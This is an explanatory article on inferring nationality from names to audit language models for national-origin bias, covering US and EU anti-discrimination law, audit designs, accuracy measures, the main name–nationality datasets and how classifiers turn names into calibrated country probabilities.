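# Inferring nationality from names to audit language models for national-origin bias: how much measurement error the name adds

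## What a name-based nationality label is and why auditors use one

A name-based nationality label is a country, or a group of countries, that a computer program or a name list assigns to a person based only on their name. Marketers, political campaigns and medical researchers use labels inferred from names. Auditors use nationality labels to check whether an automated system, such as a language model that ranks CVs or a filter that removes social media posts, treats people differently depending on where they come from.

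Suppose that an employer has a language model score CVs from 0 to 100, and an auditor wants to know whether the model gives Nigerian applicants lower scores than British ones. The employer provides 1,000 records, each with a name, a work history and a score, but no nationality. Some CVs contain clues, such as a degree from Lagos, but many Nigerians studied elsewhere, and the degree itself may have affected the score. So the auditor runs the names through a classifier, a program trained on names whose countries are known or presumed. It labels Chukwuemeka Okafor "Nigeria" and Oliver Bennett "United Kingdom". The auditor then compares the average scores of the two groups. *NameBERT* (Ming, Shi and Hu, 2026), which presents one such classifier, describes names as a practical and widely used proxy where individual data are unavailable.

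### What "Nigerian" could mean

"Nationality" in everyday speech covers several facts about a person, which usually agree but sometimes don't. Suppose an applicant named Harpreet Kaur Sandhu was born in Uganda and grew up in Kenya. Her citizenship, the legal tie between a person and a state, is Kenyan. Her ethnicity, roughly the group whose descent, language and customs she shares, is Punjabi, because her great-grandparents came from Punjab, a region that now straddles India and Pakistan. The linguistic origin of her name is also Punjabi, but that is a fact about the name, and it would still be true if a woman from Leeds with no Indian relatives became a Sandhu by marriage.

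A classifier uses only the letters in her name and would probably return "India". That label would be wrong for her passport and her birthplace, but roughly right for where her family came from. The auditor therefore has to decide what the label should match before calculating an error rate. Here, "true nationality" means whatever the auditor intends to measure, as the person would report it. Researchers choose different targets, often because of the data they have. Ming and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on the country of each researcher's institution, which can differ from the researcher's citizenship, birthplace and family origin.

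People in different countries can also share a name even when neither family has migrated. Ming and colleagues give the example of Andrey Ivanov, a name found in both Russia and Ukraine. No classifier can tell from the name alone whether an Andrey Ivanov is a Russian or Ukrainian citizen.

Anti-discrimination law in the United States uses the term national origin and defines it broadly. The main federal statute on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of national origin discrimination*, in the text current in February 2026, covers a person's own place of origin, an ancestor's place of origin, and the physical, cultural or linguistic characteristics of a national origin group. Under the EEOC's enforcement guidance (2016), the place can be a former country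 such as Yugoslavia, a region that was never a country such as Kurdistan, or the United States itself. That guidance was still in effect after the agency updated its materials in November 2025, according to the law firm note Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*. Sandhu has more than one national origin under these definitions, so she could complain of bias against Kenyans or against Punjabis.

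Title VII covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, but not citizenship. The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 separately prohibits discrimination by citizenship or immigration status. The EEOC has removed a reminder to employers about this from its national origin page, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's note *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination*.

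The boundary between national origin and citizenship has become less clear in practice, because the EEOC (2025) has made "anti-American" bias a priority and counts a preference for visa holders over American workers as a common form of it. *New EEOC Issuance on National Origin Discrimination* (2025), a legal commentary, says that the enforcement priority has changed but the law has not. Names would be a poor tool for auditing anti-American bias, since American citizens have names from all over the world.

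In the European Union, by contrast, *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which is still in force, bans discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in recruitment, pay, housing and several other areas, but Article 3(2) excludes any "difference of treatment based on nationality", meaning citizenship. Other EU rules partly fill this gap. According to the *Handbook on European non-discrimination law*, Article 18 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits nationality discrimination within the scope of the treaties, particularly when people exercise free movement between member states.

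An employer can use nationality as a pretext for excluding an ethnic group. The European Commission's *Links between migration and discrimination* (2009) examined how far the law protects people from outside the EU when that happens. Country of birth cannot, as a general rule, replace the other criteria of ethnicity, according to a Court of Justice ruling quoted in Benedi Lahuerta's training slides on EU case law.

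An auditor in Berlin who reports a gap "by nationality" may be describing something the directive doesn't cover, though it would cover the same gap "by ethnic origin". An auditor in Chicago can be less precise, because ancestry, language and place of origin all count towards the same legal category. In either city, the label "Nigeria" in a classifier's output doesn't show which of these facts the auditor has measured.

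### Why the records lack nationality

Auditors infer nationality from names mostly because nobody asked people for it. American employers with at least 100 staff, and federal contractors with at least 50, have had to file the EEO-1 form every year since 1966. *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* (Greene, 2026) reports that the form counts workers by sex, race and ethnicity in ten broad job categories. It does not record national origin, and it covers only people the employer has already hired, so it would not help auditors label job applications even if it did.

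In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending EEO-1 reporting, but employers must still file until the agency issues a final rule, according to Foley & Lardner's *EEOC Moves Forward with Proposal to End EEO-1 Reporting* (2026). The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If both proposals take effect, American employers will have less reason to collect this kind of data.

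The law sometimes limits how a company can collect demographic data. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) reports that American credit card and car loan companies at the time had to show that they did not discriminate by race, yet could not require applicants to state their race. They could invite applicants to volunteer it for compliance checks. National origin is a protected class under both of the lending statutes that the paper tabulates. Ming and colleagues cite privacy regulation more generally as a growing constraint on collecting sensitive demographic data directly.

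Mandatory bias audits do not necessarily produce the missing data. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools, and the New York City Public Advocate's September 2026 report, *Artificially Inevitable*, still treats it as the city's law on the subject. Under the guidance in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) from DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, an audit must include at least the selection or scoring rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. An employer can meet that minimum without examining national origin.

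A New York employer also cannot fill gaps in the required audit with guesses from names, because DCWP prohibits any imputed or inferred demographic data. The federal EEO-1 form is less strict, and the law firm Gibson Dunn's *NYC's Artificial Intelligence Law* notes that filers may record an employee's race by observation. A name-based study of national origin in New York would therefore have to be separate from the city's required audit.

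### Two kinds of audit

A *record audit* labels real people by their names and compares how a system treated them. The employer's 1,000 scored CVs call for one. The number it seeks is the disparity, the difference in average outcome between two groups. Chen and colleagues write it as

δ = μ(a) − μ(b),

where μ(a) is the average outcome in the advantaged group and μ(b) the average in the disadvantaged one. If British applicants average 68 points and Nigerian applicants 61, the disparity is 7 points. The auditor cannot compute this directly, because nobody knows who belongs in which group, and so uses the name-based labels in place of true nationality.

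American regulators have done the same with race. Chen and colleagues recount how the federal consumer finance regulator combined each borrower's surname and home address with census figures to estimate the probability that the borrower belonged to each race. The method supported a $98 million fine against a major car lender, but it also drew criticism, partly because tests suggested that it overstated racial gaps.

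In a *substitution audit*, the auditor writes a CV for an invented applicant and has the model score it twice, once under the name Chukwuemeka Okafor and once under the name Oliver Bennett, with nothing else changed. The auditor repeats this with many CVs and names. A consistent difference in score must come from the names.

In a record audit, the auditor uses the name to infer a real person's unknown nationality, and the resulting label can be wrong. In a substitution audit, the person is invented and the auditor varies the name. An invented person named Okafor has no true nationality for the label to get wrong, but the model may not associate the name with Nigeria, or may respond to something else about it, such as the religion or social class it suggests.

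The two designs can also disagree even when both work perfectly. If a model ignores names but marks down degrees from Lagos, a substitution audit would find no gap, because the degree stays the same when the name changes. A record audit could find a large gap, but a gap like that might equally reflect real differences in experience between the two groups of applicants, which the substitution audit holds fixed.

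Sandhu's case suggests that a label that differs from the passport is not always an error. Suppose the audited model gives lower scores to people whose names it associates with India. An auditor with perfect citizenship data would count Sandhu's lost points under "Kenya". The classifier would get her citizenship wrong and count them under "India", where they arguably belong.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) lists the association of a person's name, or a spouse's name, with a national origin group among the grounds for discrimination that the EEOC examines with particular concern. The EEOC also counts discrimination against people who only appear to be of a certain ethnic background. A substitution audit can therefore produce evidence relevant to national-origin discrimination in the United States, even though its fictitious applicants have no national origin.

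### Measuring how often the label is right

Record audits depend on the classifier's accuracy, and several measures go by similar names. An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose the 1,000 applicants come from three countries, and that a later survey reveals everybody's true nationality. A *confusion matrix* sets the truth against the labels:

| True nationality | Labelled UK | Labelled Nigeria | Labelled Ghana | Total |
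|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 765 | 25 | 10 | 800 |
| Nigeria | 25 | 120 | 5 | 150 |
| Ghana | 20 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 810 | 160 | 30 | 1,000 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all people with the right label. Here it is (765 + 120 + 15) / 1,000, or 90%.

*Recall* is the share of people of a given nationality who receive that label, so it is calculated within a row. It is 120 / 150, or 80%, for Nigeria and 15 / 50, or 30%, for Ghana.

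*Precision* is the share of people with a given label who have that nationality, calculated down a column. For Nigeria it is 120 / 160, or 75%, because the 160 people labeled Nigerian are 120 Nigerians, 25 Britons and 15 Ghanaians. The auditor averages the scores of this whole group. The other 30 Nigerians are mislabeled and counted in other groups.

Precision depends on who applied as well as on the classifier. If only 15 Nigerians had applied, with the other two groups unchanged, the same classifier with the same recall would find 12 of them. It would still label 40 Britons and Ghanaians as Nigerian, so its precision would drop from 75% to 12 / 52, about 23%. A precision figure from one population can therefore badly mislead an auditor who works with another.

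The *F1 score* combines the two measures for one country. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which is low if either of them is low. The table gives about 0.95 for the UK, 0.77 for Nigeria and 0.38 for Ghana. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of these, 0.70, so 50 Ghanaians weigh as much as 800 Britons. A program that labelled everybody British would reach 80% accuracy on this pool, and a macro-F1 of only about 0.30.

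Real classifiers show the same gap on a larger scale. One version of NameBERT reached an accuracy of 70% and a macro-F1 of 0.35 when sorting names from academic publications into 99 countries. Ming and colleagues also ran Name2Nat, an older classifier, on the same names, and it reached 47% and 0.14. The accuracy figures mostly reflect countries with many researchers in the data, such as China and the United States. Macro-F1 is a better guide than accuracy for an auditor interested in a country with few names in the data, and that country's own precision and recall are better still.

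Name-based gender classifiers can also have a low error rate overall but a high one for some groups. *What's in a Name?* compares the results of name-based tools with what 19,924 authors of social science articles reported about themselves. It reports that the most popular gender classifier was wrong 4.6% of the time overall, but 43% of the time for Chinese women.

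## Where the name–nationality pairs come from

A classifier learns to predict whatever its training labels record, which is often not citizenship. Suppose a chemist named Ngozi Eze was born in Lagos, became a British citizen and has only published from a university in Toronto. Her label could be Nigeria, the United Kingdom or Canada, depending on who collected the data. An audit that relies on the classifier reproduces the collector's choice. The main collections come from Wikipedia biographies, email and Twitter accounts, and the addresses on academic papers.

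### Wikipedia biographies

*Nationality Prediction from Name* describes how Park built NaNa, the dataset behind Name2Nat. Park downloaded the June 2020 English Wikipedia and used the categories at the foot of each page to identify people and label their nationality. A page was treated as being about a person if it had a category such as "1961 births", and the most frequent nationality word in its categories became that person's label. This produced 1,112,902 names with 173 labels. Park set aside 890,248 of the names for training.

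The training names include 241,772 Americans (27%), 22,692 Indians and 9,494 Chinese. Laos has 26 names, Kyrgyzstan 16, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines 8. Some of this imbalance reflects who has a biography in English, but some seems to be an unintended effect of the labelling rule. Norway has 13,512 training names, while Denmark has 32 and Turkey 79. The labels for Denmark and Turkey are "Dane" and "Turk", but Wikipedia's categories normally use the adjective, as in "Danish footballers", so Park's search probably missed nearly all the Danes and Turks. The same may be true of Laos, where the label is "Lao" but the usual category word is "Laotian".

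NaNa has no label for Spanish, Swedish, Polish, Swiss or South African people, although Catalans, Basques, Tamils and Tibetans each have one. A classifier trained on it cannot label anyone Polish. British people are split among the labels "British", "English" and "Welsh", which an auditor would have to combine.

Later users of NaNa have had to discard much of it. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (Inoshita, 2026) kept only the 99 of 173 nationalities that had at least 500 names, then capped each at 800 names so that Americans would not dominate the data. This left 75,345 names.

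The largest public collection is more recent and comes from *Differentiating Emigration from Return Migration of Scholars Using Name-Based Nationality Detection Models*. Ghorbanpour, Malaguth and Akbaritabar (2025) merged seven datasets drawn from Wikipedia into 2,634,445 unique name–nationality pairs. They accepted a page if it gave a nationality, a birthplace or a citizenship, so a label may record any of the three. One of the seven datasets, a list of politicians, was missing about half its nationalities. The researchers filled the gaps from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and used birthplace where DBpedia gave no nationality. As a result, Georg Heinrich Schnell, a German born in China, was labelled China.

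Another of the seven comes from Le, Himmelstein and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of scientific society-awarded honors reveals disparities*. They took the nationality of 708,493 living people from the first sentence of each person's Wikipedia biography ("is an American novelist") or, failing that, from the sidebar, which often gives a birthplace. Under a version of Wikipedia's *Manual of Style/Biography* archived in 2022, the opening should usually give the country where the person is a citizen, national or permanent resident, and should leave out ethnicity and birthplace unless they are relevant to the person's fame. A label taken from the first sentence therefore reflects citizenship or permanent residence more than ancestry. As Le and colleagues point out, an Israeli scientist may not have a Hebrew name.

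Automatic extraction also introduces errors. Ghorbanpour and colleagues found an American, Arthur Glasser, labeled "China". They explain that such errors occur when a biography mentions a country where the person studied or lived. They judged most of the pairs correct but gave no error rate.

### Email and Twitter accounts

NamePrism, a free classifier for academic research, is built on 74 million labelled names from 118 countries, which Ye, Han and colleagues (2017) gathered and sorted into 39 groups in *Nationality Classification Using Name Embeddings*. About 68 million of the names came from an email company, and the paper does not explain how the company knew each user's country.

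The other 6 million came from Twitter, which the researchers added because some regions had too few email users. They collected 43 million profiles of people who followed regional celebrities. About 9 million of these had a well-formed name and some text in the location field. The researchers looked up the most common locations in Google Maps and used the country as the label. A Twitter location is at best where someone lives, so an Indian engineer in Berlin would count as German.

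Internet users are a broader group than people with Wikipedia biographies, but coverage of countries is still very uneven. Ye and colleagues had at least ten times as many names from the UK as from South Africa, although the two countries have similar populations. Their results cover about 3,000 names from Central Asia and 47,000 from the Maghreb, in north-west Africa, compared with 3.1 million from Spanish-speaking countries.

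NamePrism also draws on 57 million email contact lists. These have no nationality labels, and the classifier uses them only to learn which names tend to appear together. Both the lists and the labelled email names are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check them. Commercial tools can be even harder to examine. *How well does NamSor perform in predicting the country of origin*, which evaluates one such tool, describes NamSor's method as relatively opaque to non-specialists and says only that it "likely relies on large databases".

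### Addresses on academic papers

Ming and colleagues built the training data for NameBERT from the Open Academic Graph, a database of more than 130 million publications. They used the text after the last comma in an author's affiliation as the nationality label, so "University of Oxford, UK" gave the label UK. This produced 1.59 million pairs. They then dropped entries that listed affiliations in more than one country, which left 1.34 million pairs from 99 countries.

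That step removes some researchers who have moved abroad, but it would keep Eze, who has published only from Toronto. Results from Scopus, another publication database, suggest that people like her are common in some countries. When Ghorbanpour and colleagues ran their own classifier on the names of 8.2 million Scopus authors, it classified 97% of those at Chinese institutions as Chinese, but only 73% of those at German institutions as German. In the United States, it classified 38% as English and 14% as Chinese. The classifier makes errors, and many of the US researchers with Chinese names are no doubt citizens. Even so, working in the United States is a much weaker guide to where a researcher's name comes from than working in China.

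China, the United States and France dominate the Open Academic Graph pairs, while ten countries, including Bhutan and North Korea, have fewer than 50 names each. The data also lean towards older people. Ming and colleagues compared first names among authors at American institutions with US birth records for 1954 to 1999. Paul and George were about as frequent as expected from the birth records, but Ashley was less than a quarter as frequent and Brittany about an eighth, because younger people have had less time to publish. An auditor of entry-level job applications would see many names like Ashley and Brittany.

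If Eze had a Wikipedia page and a Twitter account, the four collections would treat her differently:

| Collection | Pairs | Labels | Eze's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| NaNa (Park) | 1.11 million | 173 nationalities | British or Nigerian, whichever word is more frequent in her categories |
| Merged Wikipedia data (Ghorbanpour and colleagues) | 2.25 million after exclusions | 175 countries | United Kingdom or Nigeria |
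| NamePrism (Ye and colleagues) | 74 million | 118 countries in 39 groups | None, because the data omit Canada |
| Open Academic Graph (Ming and colleagues) | 1.34 million | 99 countries | Canada |

### A language model's check on the labels

Ming and colleagues tried to measure how noisy their affiliation labels were. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, a sample of the pairs and asked whether each name was reasonably common in the country on its label. The answer was yes for 84% of the pairs, with rates ranging from about 95% for East Asian countries to about 60% for African ones.

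GPT-4o had no information about the people, so it could only compare each name with those it associates with a nationality. The check therefore favours stereotypical names, and the 16% is not an error rate. A Ghanaian called Grace Johnson might fail the check even though her label is right. If the target is citizenship, a Malaysian citizen called Wang Wei who works in Beijing would pass with the wrong label.

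The regional figures are also hard to compare because the researchers applied a stricter rule to countries with distinctive naming customs, where a name had to be characteristic of the country, not just plausible. The low figure for Africa could mean that the labels are worse there, that GPT-4o knows less about African names, or that many Africans have English, French, Portuguese or Arabic names. Ye and colleagues, for instance, found that Angola and Mozambique, on opposite coasts, have similar names because Portugal colonised both.

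Ming and colleagues also had GPT-5 invent up to about 5,000 names for each of 57 countries with few real names, and they trained a second version of NameBERT on the enlarged set. The second version did much better when the test included other names from GPT-5, but only slightly better on real academic names and slightly worse overall on Wikipedia names. This suggests that GPT-5's names resemble each other more than they resemble the names of real people. That is a particular concern in audits of language models, because the labels and the behaviour they are meant to test could share the same stereotypes.

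### Countries that the data leave out

Ghorbanpour and colleagues removed the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa from their training data, along with every country that had fewer than 100 names. This cut the collection from 2.63 million pairs to 2.25 million.

The researchers removed the five countries because they judged the names there too mixed. They scored each country from 0 to 1 by its entropy, a measure of how evenly its names spread over different letter sequences. The five scored between 0.93 and 1.00, against an average of 0.72. The UK scored 0.90, but the researchers kept it to represent English names. After the removal, the classifier's F1 score for the UK rose from 0.54 to 0.77. Much of that gain probably comes from the task being easier, because a classifier with no label for the United States cannot misclassify a Briton as American.

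The classifier also cannot label anyone American, because the United States is not among its 175 countries. It will probably label an Emily Carter from Ohio British. Suppose an American employer's applicants include 700 Americans and 30 Britons, all with English names, and the classifier labels all of them "United Kingdom". The precision of that label is 30 / 730, or about 4%. An auditor who then reported that Nigerian applicants scored lower than British ones would be comparing people with Nigerian names, many of them perhaps American too, with a group that is almost entirely American.

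The missing label affects the 2025 study's migration results. The study reports that 79% of the scholars who moved from the United States to China in the most recent period had Chinese names, and it counts them as returning home. The researchers acknowledge that some must have been born in the United States, but the classifier cannot label them American.

NamePrism's data omit the United States, Canada and Australia for the same reason. In NaNa, by contrast, "American" is the largest label by far. It covers names from every part of the world, so training on NaNa can bias a classifier toward predicting "American" for almost any name.

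### Names that several countries share

Better data collection could fix the missing Danes and Poles, but it cannot separate the Russian Andrey Ivanovs from the Ukrainian ones. The best a program can do is to pick the most common country for each name, which gives a maximum accuracy of

A* = Σₓ P(x) · max_c P(c | x).

Here P(x) is the share of the population with the name x, and P(c | x) is the share of those people who come from country c. If 70 of every 100 Andrey Ivanovs in a pool of applicants are Russian and 30 are Ukrainian, the best possible program labels them all Russian, so it is right 70% of the time but mislabels all the Ukrainians.

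The name "Y. Wang" appears in 14 countries in the Open Academic Graph data, and 56.5% of its appearances are in China. NameBERT predicts China with a confidence of 0.553, so for this name it is about as good as a classifier can be on those data. That limit would be different among job applicants in Taipei or Toronto, because the probability of each country given a name depends on the population.

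Ming and colleagues found about 17,000 names, or 1.2%, in at least two countries, and they regard the resulting noise as limited. But this figure includes only full names that the collection records in more than one country. A rare name that appears once could easily belong to people in other countries who have never published a paper. The figure also omits different names that are equally uninformative about nationality, such as two Spanish names that would both be unremarkable in either Peru or Colombia.

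Most of the collections attach a single country to each person and keep little or no record of how common a name is in each place, which obscures this ambiguity. Wikipedia, for example, has pages for four men named Alexander Stein, who are German, American, Latvian and Russian. Ghorbanpour and colleagues kept only unique name–nationality pairs, so a name with a thousand German bearers and one Latvian bearer would count once for each country. Ye and colleagues kept more of this information in NamePrism's data by storing how often each first name and surname occurs in each country.

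A single recorded nationality also distorts the scoring of classifiers. Inoshita gives the example of someone named Lee who is recorded as Chinese but whom a classifier labels Korean. Inoshita argues that counting this as a complete error is too strict, and so also checks whether the recorded country is among the classifier's top few guesses. That makes the scoring fairer, but an auditor who needs to put each Lee in one group would still misplace many of them.

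An auditor may not be able to tell from the output that an inferred nationality is wrong. According to Park, Name2Nat returns a probability of 1.0 for any name that already appears in Wikipedia, so it could assign a job applicant the nationality of a foreign footballer with the same name and report no uncertainty.

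## How a classifier turns the letters of a name into a country

Suppose one of the 1,000 applicants signs her name in Cyrillic, as Милица Ковачевић. A typical classifier first rewrites the name in plain Latin letters, as "milica kovacevic". It splits this into short sequences of letters, such as "kov" and "vic", and uses them to calculate a score for each country it covers. It then converts the scores into probabilities and returns the most probable country.

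Real classifiers cover dozens of countries, and Kovačević is a common surname in several of them, including Bosnia and Montenegro. This example uses a classifier with only three labels to keep the arithmetic short. It gives the name Milica Kovačević a score of 2.0 for Serbia, 1.8 for Croatia and 0.5 for Russia.

### Cleaning the name

The first step, converting the name to Latin letters, discards evidence. Serbs write in both Cyrillic and Latin letters, whereas Croats write almost entirely in Latin ones, so the applicant's original Cyrillic spelling made Croatia very unlikely. The converted form, "kovacevic", gives little reason to prefer one country over the other.

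Ghorbanpour and colleagues also put every name in lower case, dropped titles such as "Dr" and stripped the accents. This turned Miladin Ševarlić into "miladin sevarlic", which is still readable, but Søren Hess-Olesen into "sren hess olesen". Software can split "ü" into a "u" and two dots and then delete the dots, but it can't split "ø" this way, so it deletes the whole letter. The same procedure would probably turn the Serbian surname Đorđević into "orevic".

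Removing accented and other special letters does less damage than it seems to if the auditor cleans the applicants' names in the same way, because a classifier can learn that "sren" is Danish. It does more damage if the employer's database already stores the name as "Soren", which may have been rare in the training data. These letters also help identify the country, since "ø" points to Denmark or Norway and "ș" to Romania or Moldova. Ghorbanpour and colleagues acknowledge that removing them may have discarded useful information.

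Romanisation can add information as well as remove it. The same Chinese surname is usually Zhang in mainland China, Chang in Taiwan and Cheung in Hong Kong, so the spelling an applicant chose helps indicate where she comes from. If the auditor's software romanises the name instead, it will write Zhang for all three. Inoshita, who tested only romanised names, notes that different romanisation methods can spell one name several ways, and that the original script would have been a strong clue.

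### Counting letter sequences

The simplest classifiers count character n-grams, which are sequences of n letters. With ^ marking the start and $ the end, "kovacevic" contains nine sequences of length three: ^ko, kov, ova, vac, ace, cev, evi, vic and ic$. The markers let the classifier distinguish "ic" at the end of a surname, which suggests the former Yugoslavia, from "ic" in the middle, as in Nicholson, which doesn't.

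Some sequences occur in names from everywhere, so the classifier gives more weight to rare ones. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2020), in *It's All in the Name*, used a standard weighting called TF-IDF to predict religion from Indian names. The weight of a sequence t in a given name is

x(t) = (Nₜ / N) · [ln((1 + n) / (1 + Dₜ)) + 1],

where Nₜ is the number of times t occurs in the name, N is the length of the name, n is the number of names in the training data, and Dₜ is how many of those names contain t. The part in square brackets is about 3.3 for a sequence found in a tenth of all names and 7.9 for one found in a thousandth.

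A linear model then adds up the evidence for each country c:

score(c) = b(c) + Σₜ w(c, t) · x(t).

Training sets the numbers w and b. A large positive w for "vic" and Serbia means "vic" raises Serbia's score. Anyone can print these numbers and check which letters led to a label.

Such a model largely picks up the sounds and spelling habits of a language. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi found that Muslim names in India contain more of the letters F, Q and Z, which represent sounds that Sanskrit lacks, and fewer of P, V and X, which represent sounds that Classical Arabic lacks. Their linear models did at least as well as a more complex neural network and labelled everybody, whereas an older method that looked up whole names in a list could classify fewer than 60% of people. In *Name-Ethnicity Classification from Open Sources* (2009), Ambekar, Ward and colleagues scored fragments of names with hidden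 Markov models, which estimate how likely each group is to produce a given string of letters, and found that the ending "-ensen" was strong evidence of a Nordic name.

The main weakness of a linear model is that it only adds up the scores of a name's parts, so it cannot learn that two parts together are stronger evidence for a country than the sum of their scores. For example, Jennifer is an English first name and Santos is a Portuguese and Spanish surname, but the combination is typical of the Philippines.

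### Networks that process the whole name

A recurrent network can learn such combinations. It takes one letter at a time and keeps a running summary of what has come before, in the form of a list of numbers. After each letter it calculates a new summary from the old one:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ),

where xₜ is the current letter and f is a function whose details the network learns in training. By the time it reaches the end of "jennifer santos", the summary can still carry information from "jennifer", and the network calculates the country scores from it. Name2Nat, the classifier trained on Wikipedia names, is of this type. It runs through the name in both directions, so that information from the first letters does not fade.

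Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, compare all parts of the name with each other at once. They differ mainly in what they count as a part. ByT5, which Ghorbanpour and colleagues chose, splits text into bytes, the units in which computers store it. A plain letter takes one byte, "š" takes two and most Chinese characters take three. ByT5 can therefore process any script and any misspelling, but the researchers had already removed nearly everything except the letters a to z when cleaning their data.

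NameBERT and XLM-RoBERTa instead split a name into subwords, fragments from a fixed vocabulary built from ordinary text. "Kovacevic" might become "kova" and "cevic", or "ko", "vac", "evi" and "c", depending on which fragments were frequent in that text. Ming and colleagues built NameBERT from a version of the BERT language model already trained on text in many languages. NameBERT puts a marker in front of the fragments, and the network's layers combine information from the whole name into a list of numbers at the marker's position. A final linear step turns the list into 99 country scores.

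Inoshita found that a linear n-gram model beat XLM-RoBERTa at picking the country, and suggested that splitting names into subwords may break up informative letter patterns. Subword splitting can't be the whole explanation, because CANINE, a transformer that works with single characters, did no better than XLM-RoBERTa in the same test.

The ranking of methods also depends heavily on the data. fastText is a simple network that averages learned vectors for n-grams. When Ghorbanpour and colleagues trained both fastText and ByT5 on Wikipedia names from 175 countries, fastText came within about three percentage points of ByT5. It came last of six methods when trained on Inoshita's 60,000 names.

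### From scores to probabilities

Whatever the network, the usual conversion from scores to probabilities is a formula called softmax:

P(c) = e^score(c) / Σₖ e^score(k).

It makes every score positive by raising the number e, about 2.718, to that power, and then divides by the total so that the results add up to 100%. For Milica Kovačević:

| Country | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
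| Serbia | 2.0 | 7.39 | 49% |
| Croatia | 1.8 | 6.05 | 40% |
| Russia | 0.5 | 1.65 | 11% |
| Total | | 15.09 | 100% |

The classifier returns "Serbia", to which it assigns a probability of 49%. If its probabilities are calibrated, 49 of every 100 people with results like these are Serbian, so the label is wrong about half the time even though "Serbia" is the best single guess.

The probabilities may not be calibrated. Suppose the classifier had tripled all its scores, to 6.0, 5.4 and 1.5. Softmax would now give 64%, 35% and 1%, but the order of the countries and the label would stay the same, so a test of accuracy would not detect the difference. An auditor has to check calibration separately, by collecting names that received about 64% for some country and checking whether about 64% of the people come from there.

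NameBERT learns by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty equal to −ln P(true country) for each name. If Milica is Croatian and the classifier gave Croatia 40%, the penalty is −ln 0.40, or 0.92. At 70%, it would have been 0.36. On average, the penalty is lowest when the probabilities match the actual shares in the training data. Still, *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that classifiers are often over-confident on new cases and need calibrating after training. The paper also distinguishes calibration for all classes from calibration for a single class, which matters here because a classifier could be well calibrated for Serbia but give probabilities that are too high for Croatia.

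Some methods don't produce probabilities. The linear model that did best in Inoshita's comparison of trained classifiers is a support vector machine, whose scores only measure how far a name lies from the boundary between countries. Inoshita converted these scores to probabilities with Platt scaling, which uses names whose countries are known to fit an S-shaped curve relating scores to outcomes.

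### Learning from who writes to whom

NamePrism gets its probabilities in another way, and mostly without looking at letters. Ye and colleagues combined three quantities for each nationality group N:

P(N | first name, surname) ∝ P(first name | N) · P(surname | N) · P(N).

The first two are the share of people in the group who have that first name and the share who have that surname. The third is the group's share of the population. The sign ∝ means the results still need dividing by their total. In an example from Ye and colleagues, the surname Lee is common in both China and the UK, and the first name distinguishes Qiang Lee from John Lee.

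For a first name or surname that occurs more than five times in the labelled data, NamePrism measures how common it is in each group. Many names are rarer, and for these it uses the 57 million email contact lists. The researchers sorted each list by how often and how recently the account holder had been in touch with each person. They treated the top of the list like a sentence and applied a method designed for learning the meanings of words. The method gives every name an *embedding*, a list of 100 numbers, and names that tend to appear in the same contact lists get similar numbers. NamePrism finds the well-documented names whose embeddings are most similar to the rare name's and averages their nationalities.

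This works because people write disproportionately to others of their own background. It can place a surname whose spelling gives no clue, as long as people who have it write to people whose names are better known. The signal is stronger for some groups than for others. When Ye and colleagues tested the embeddings against US census categories, the nearest neighbour of a typically white surname was also typically white 94% of the time, compared with 59% for Black surnames. They link the scattering of Black surnames to slavery, when many Black people took the same surnames as white people.

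NamePrism uses prefixes and suffixes of three to five letters only if neither part of the name has usable counts or an embedding. As a last resort, it uses the script, so it classifies a name in Hangul, the Korean alphabet, as probably Korean.

The formula assumes that first names and surnames are independent within a nationality, which can fail in a country like Malaysia. Suppose that a quarter of Malaysians have both a Chinese first name and a Chinese surname, and the rest have neither. The formula would multiply 1/4 by 1/4 to get 1/16, understating how common fully Chinese names are in Malaysia by a factor of four. It makes no such error for China, where nearly everybody has both. It would therefore overestimate the probability that a Malaysian called Tan Wei Ming is from China.

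### The same name in a different population

The term P(N) in NamePrism's formula is a base rate, the share of each nationality in the population. Other classifiers have no explicit base rate but learn one from their training data. In both cases, the base rate can determine which nationality the classifier assigns to a name.

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 people in country A have a certain name, compared with 1 in 10,000 in country B and nobody elsewhere. The name is ten times as common in A. But if 1% of the training data come from A and 30% from B, Bayes' rule gives

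P(A | name) = (0.001 × 0.01) / (0.001 × 0.01 + 0.0001 × 0.30) = 25%.

A perfectly trained classifier will label the name "B" and be right three times out of four on its training data. If an employer receives equal numbers of applications from A and B, the shares cancel out. The probability that an applicant with this name comes from A is then 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001), or 91%, so the label "B" is wrong for ten of every eleven applicants with the name.

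An auditor who knows the make-up of the applicant pool can correct for this without retraining the classifier. For each country, let r(c) be its share of the new population divided by its share of the training data. The new probability is

P_new(c | name) = P(c | name) · r(c) / Σₖ P(k | name) · r(k).

In the example, r is 50 / 1 = 50 for A and 50 / 30 = 1.67 for B. The weighted values are 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 and 0.75 × 1.67 = 1.25, so A's share of the total is 12.5 / 13.75, again 91%. The same correction applies to any classifier whose mix of cases changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a diagnostic classifier during an outbreak, when the same symptoms should lead to a different diagnosis.

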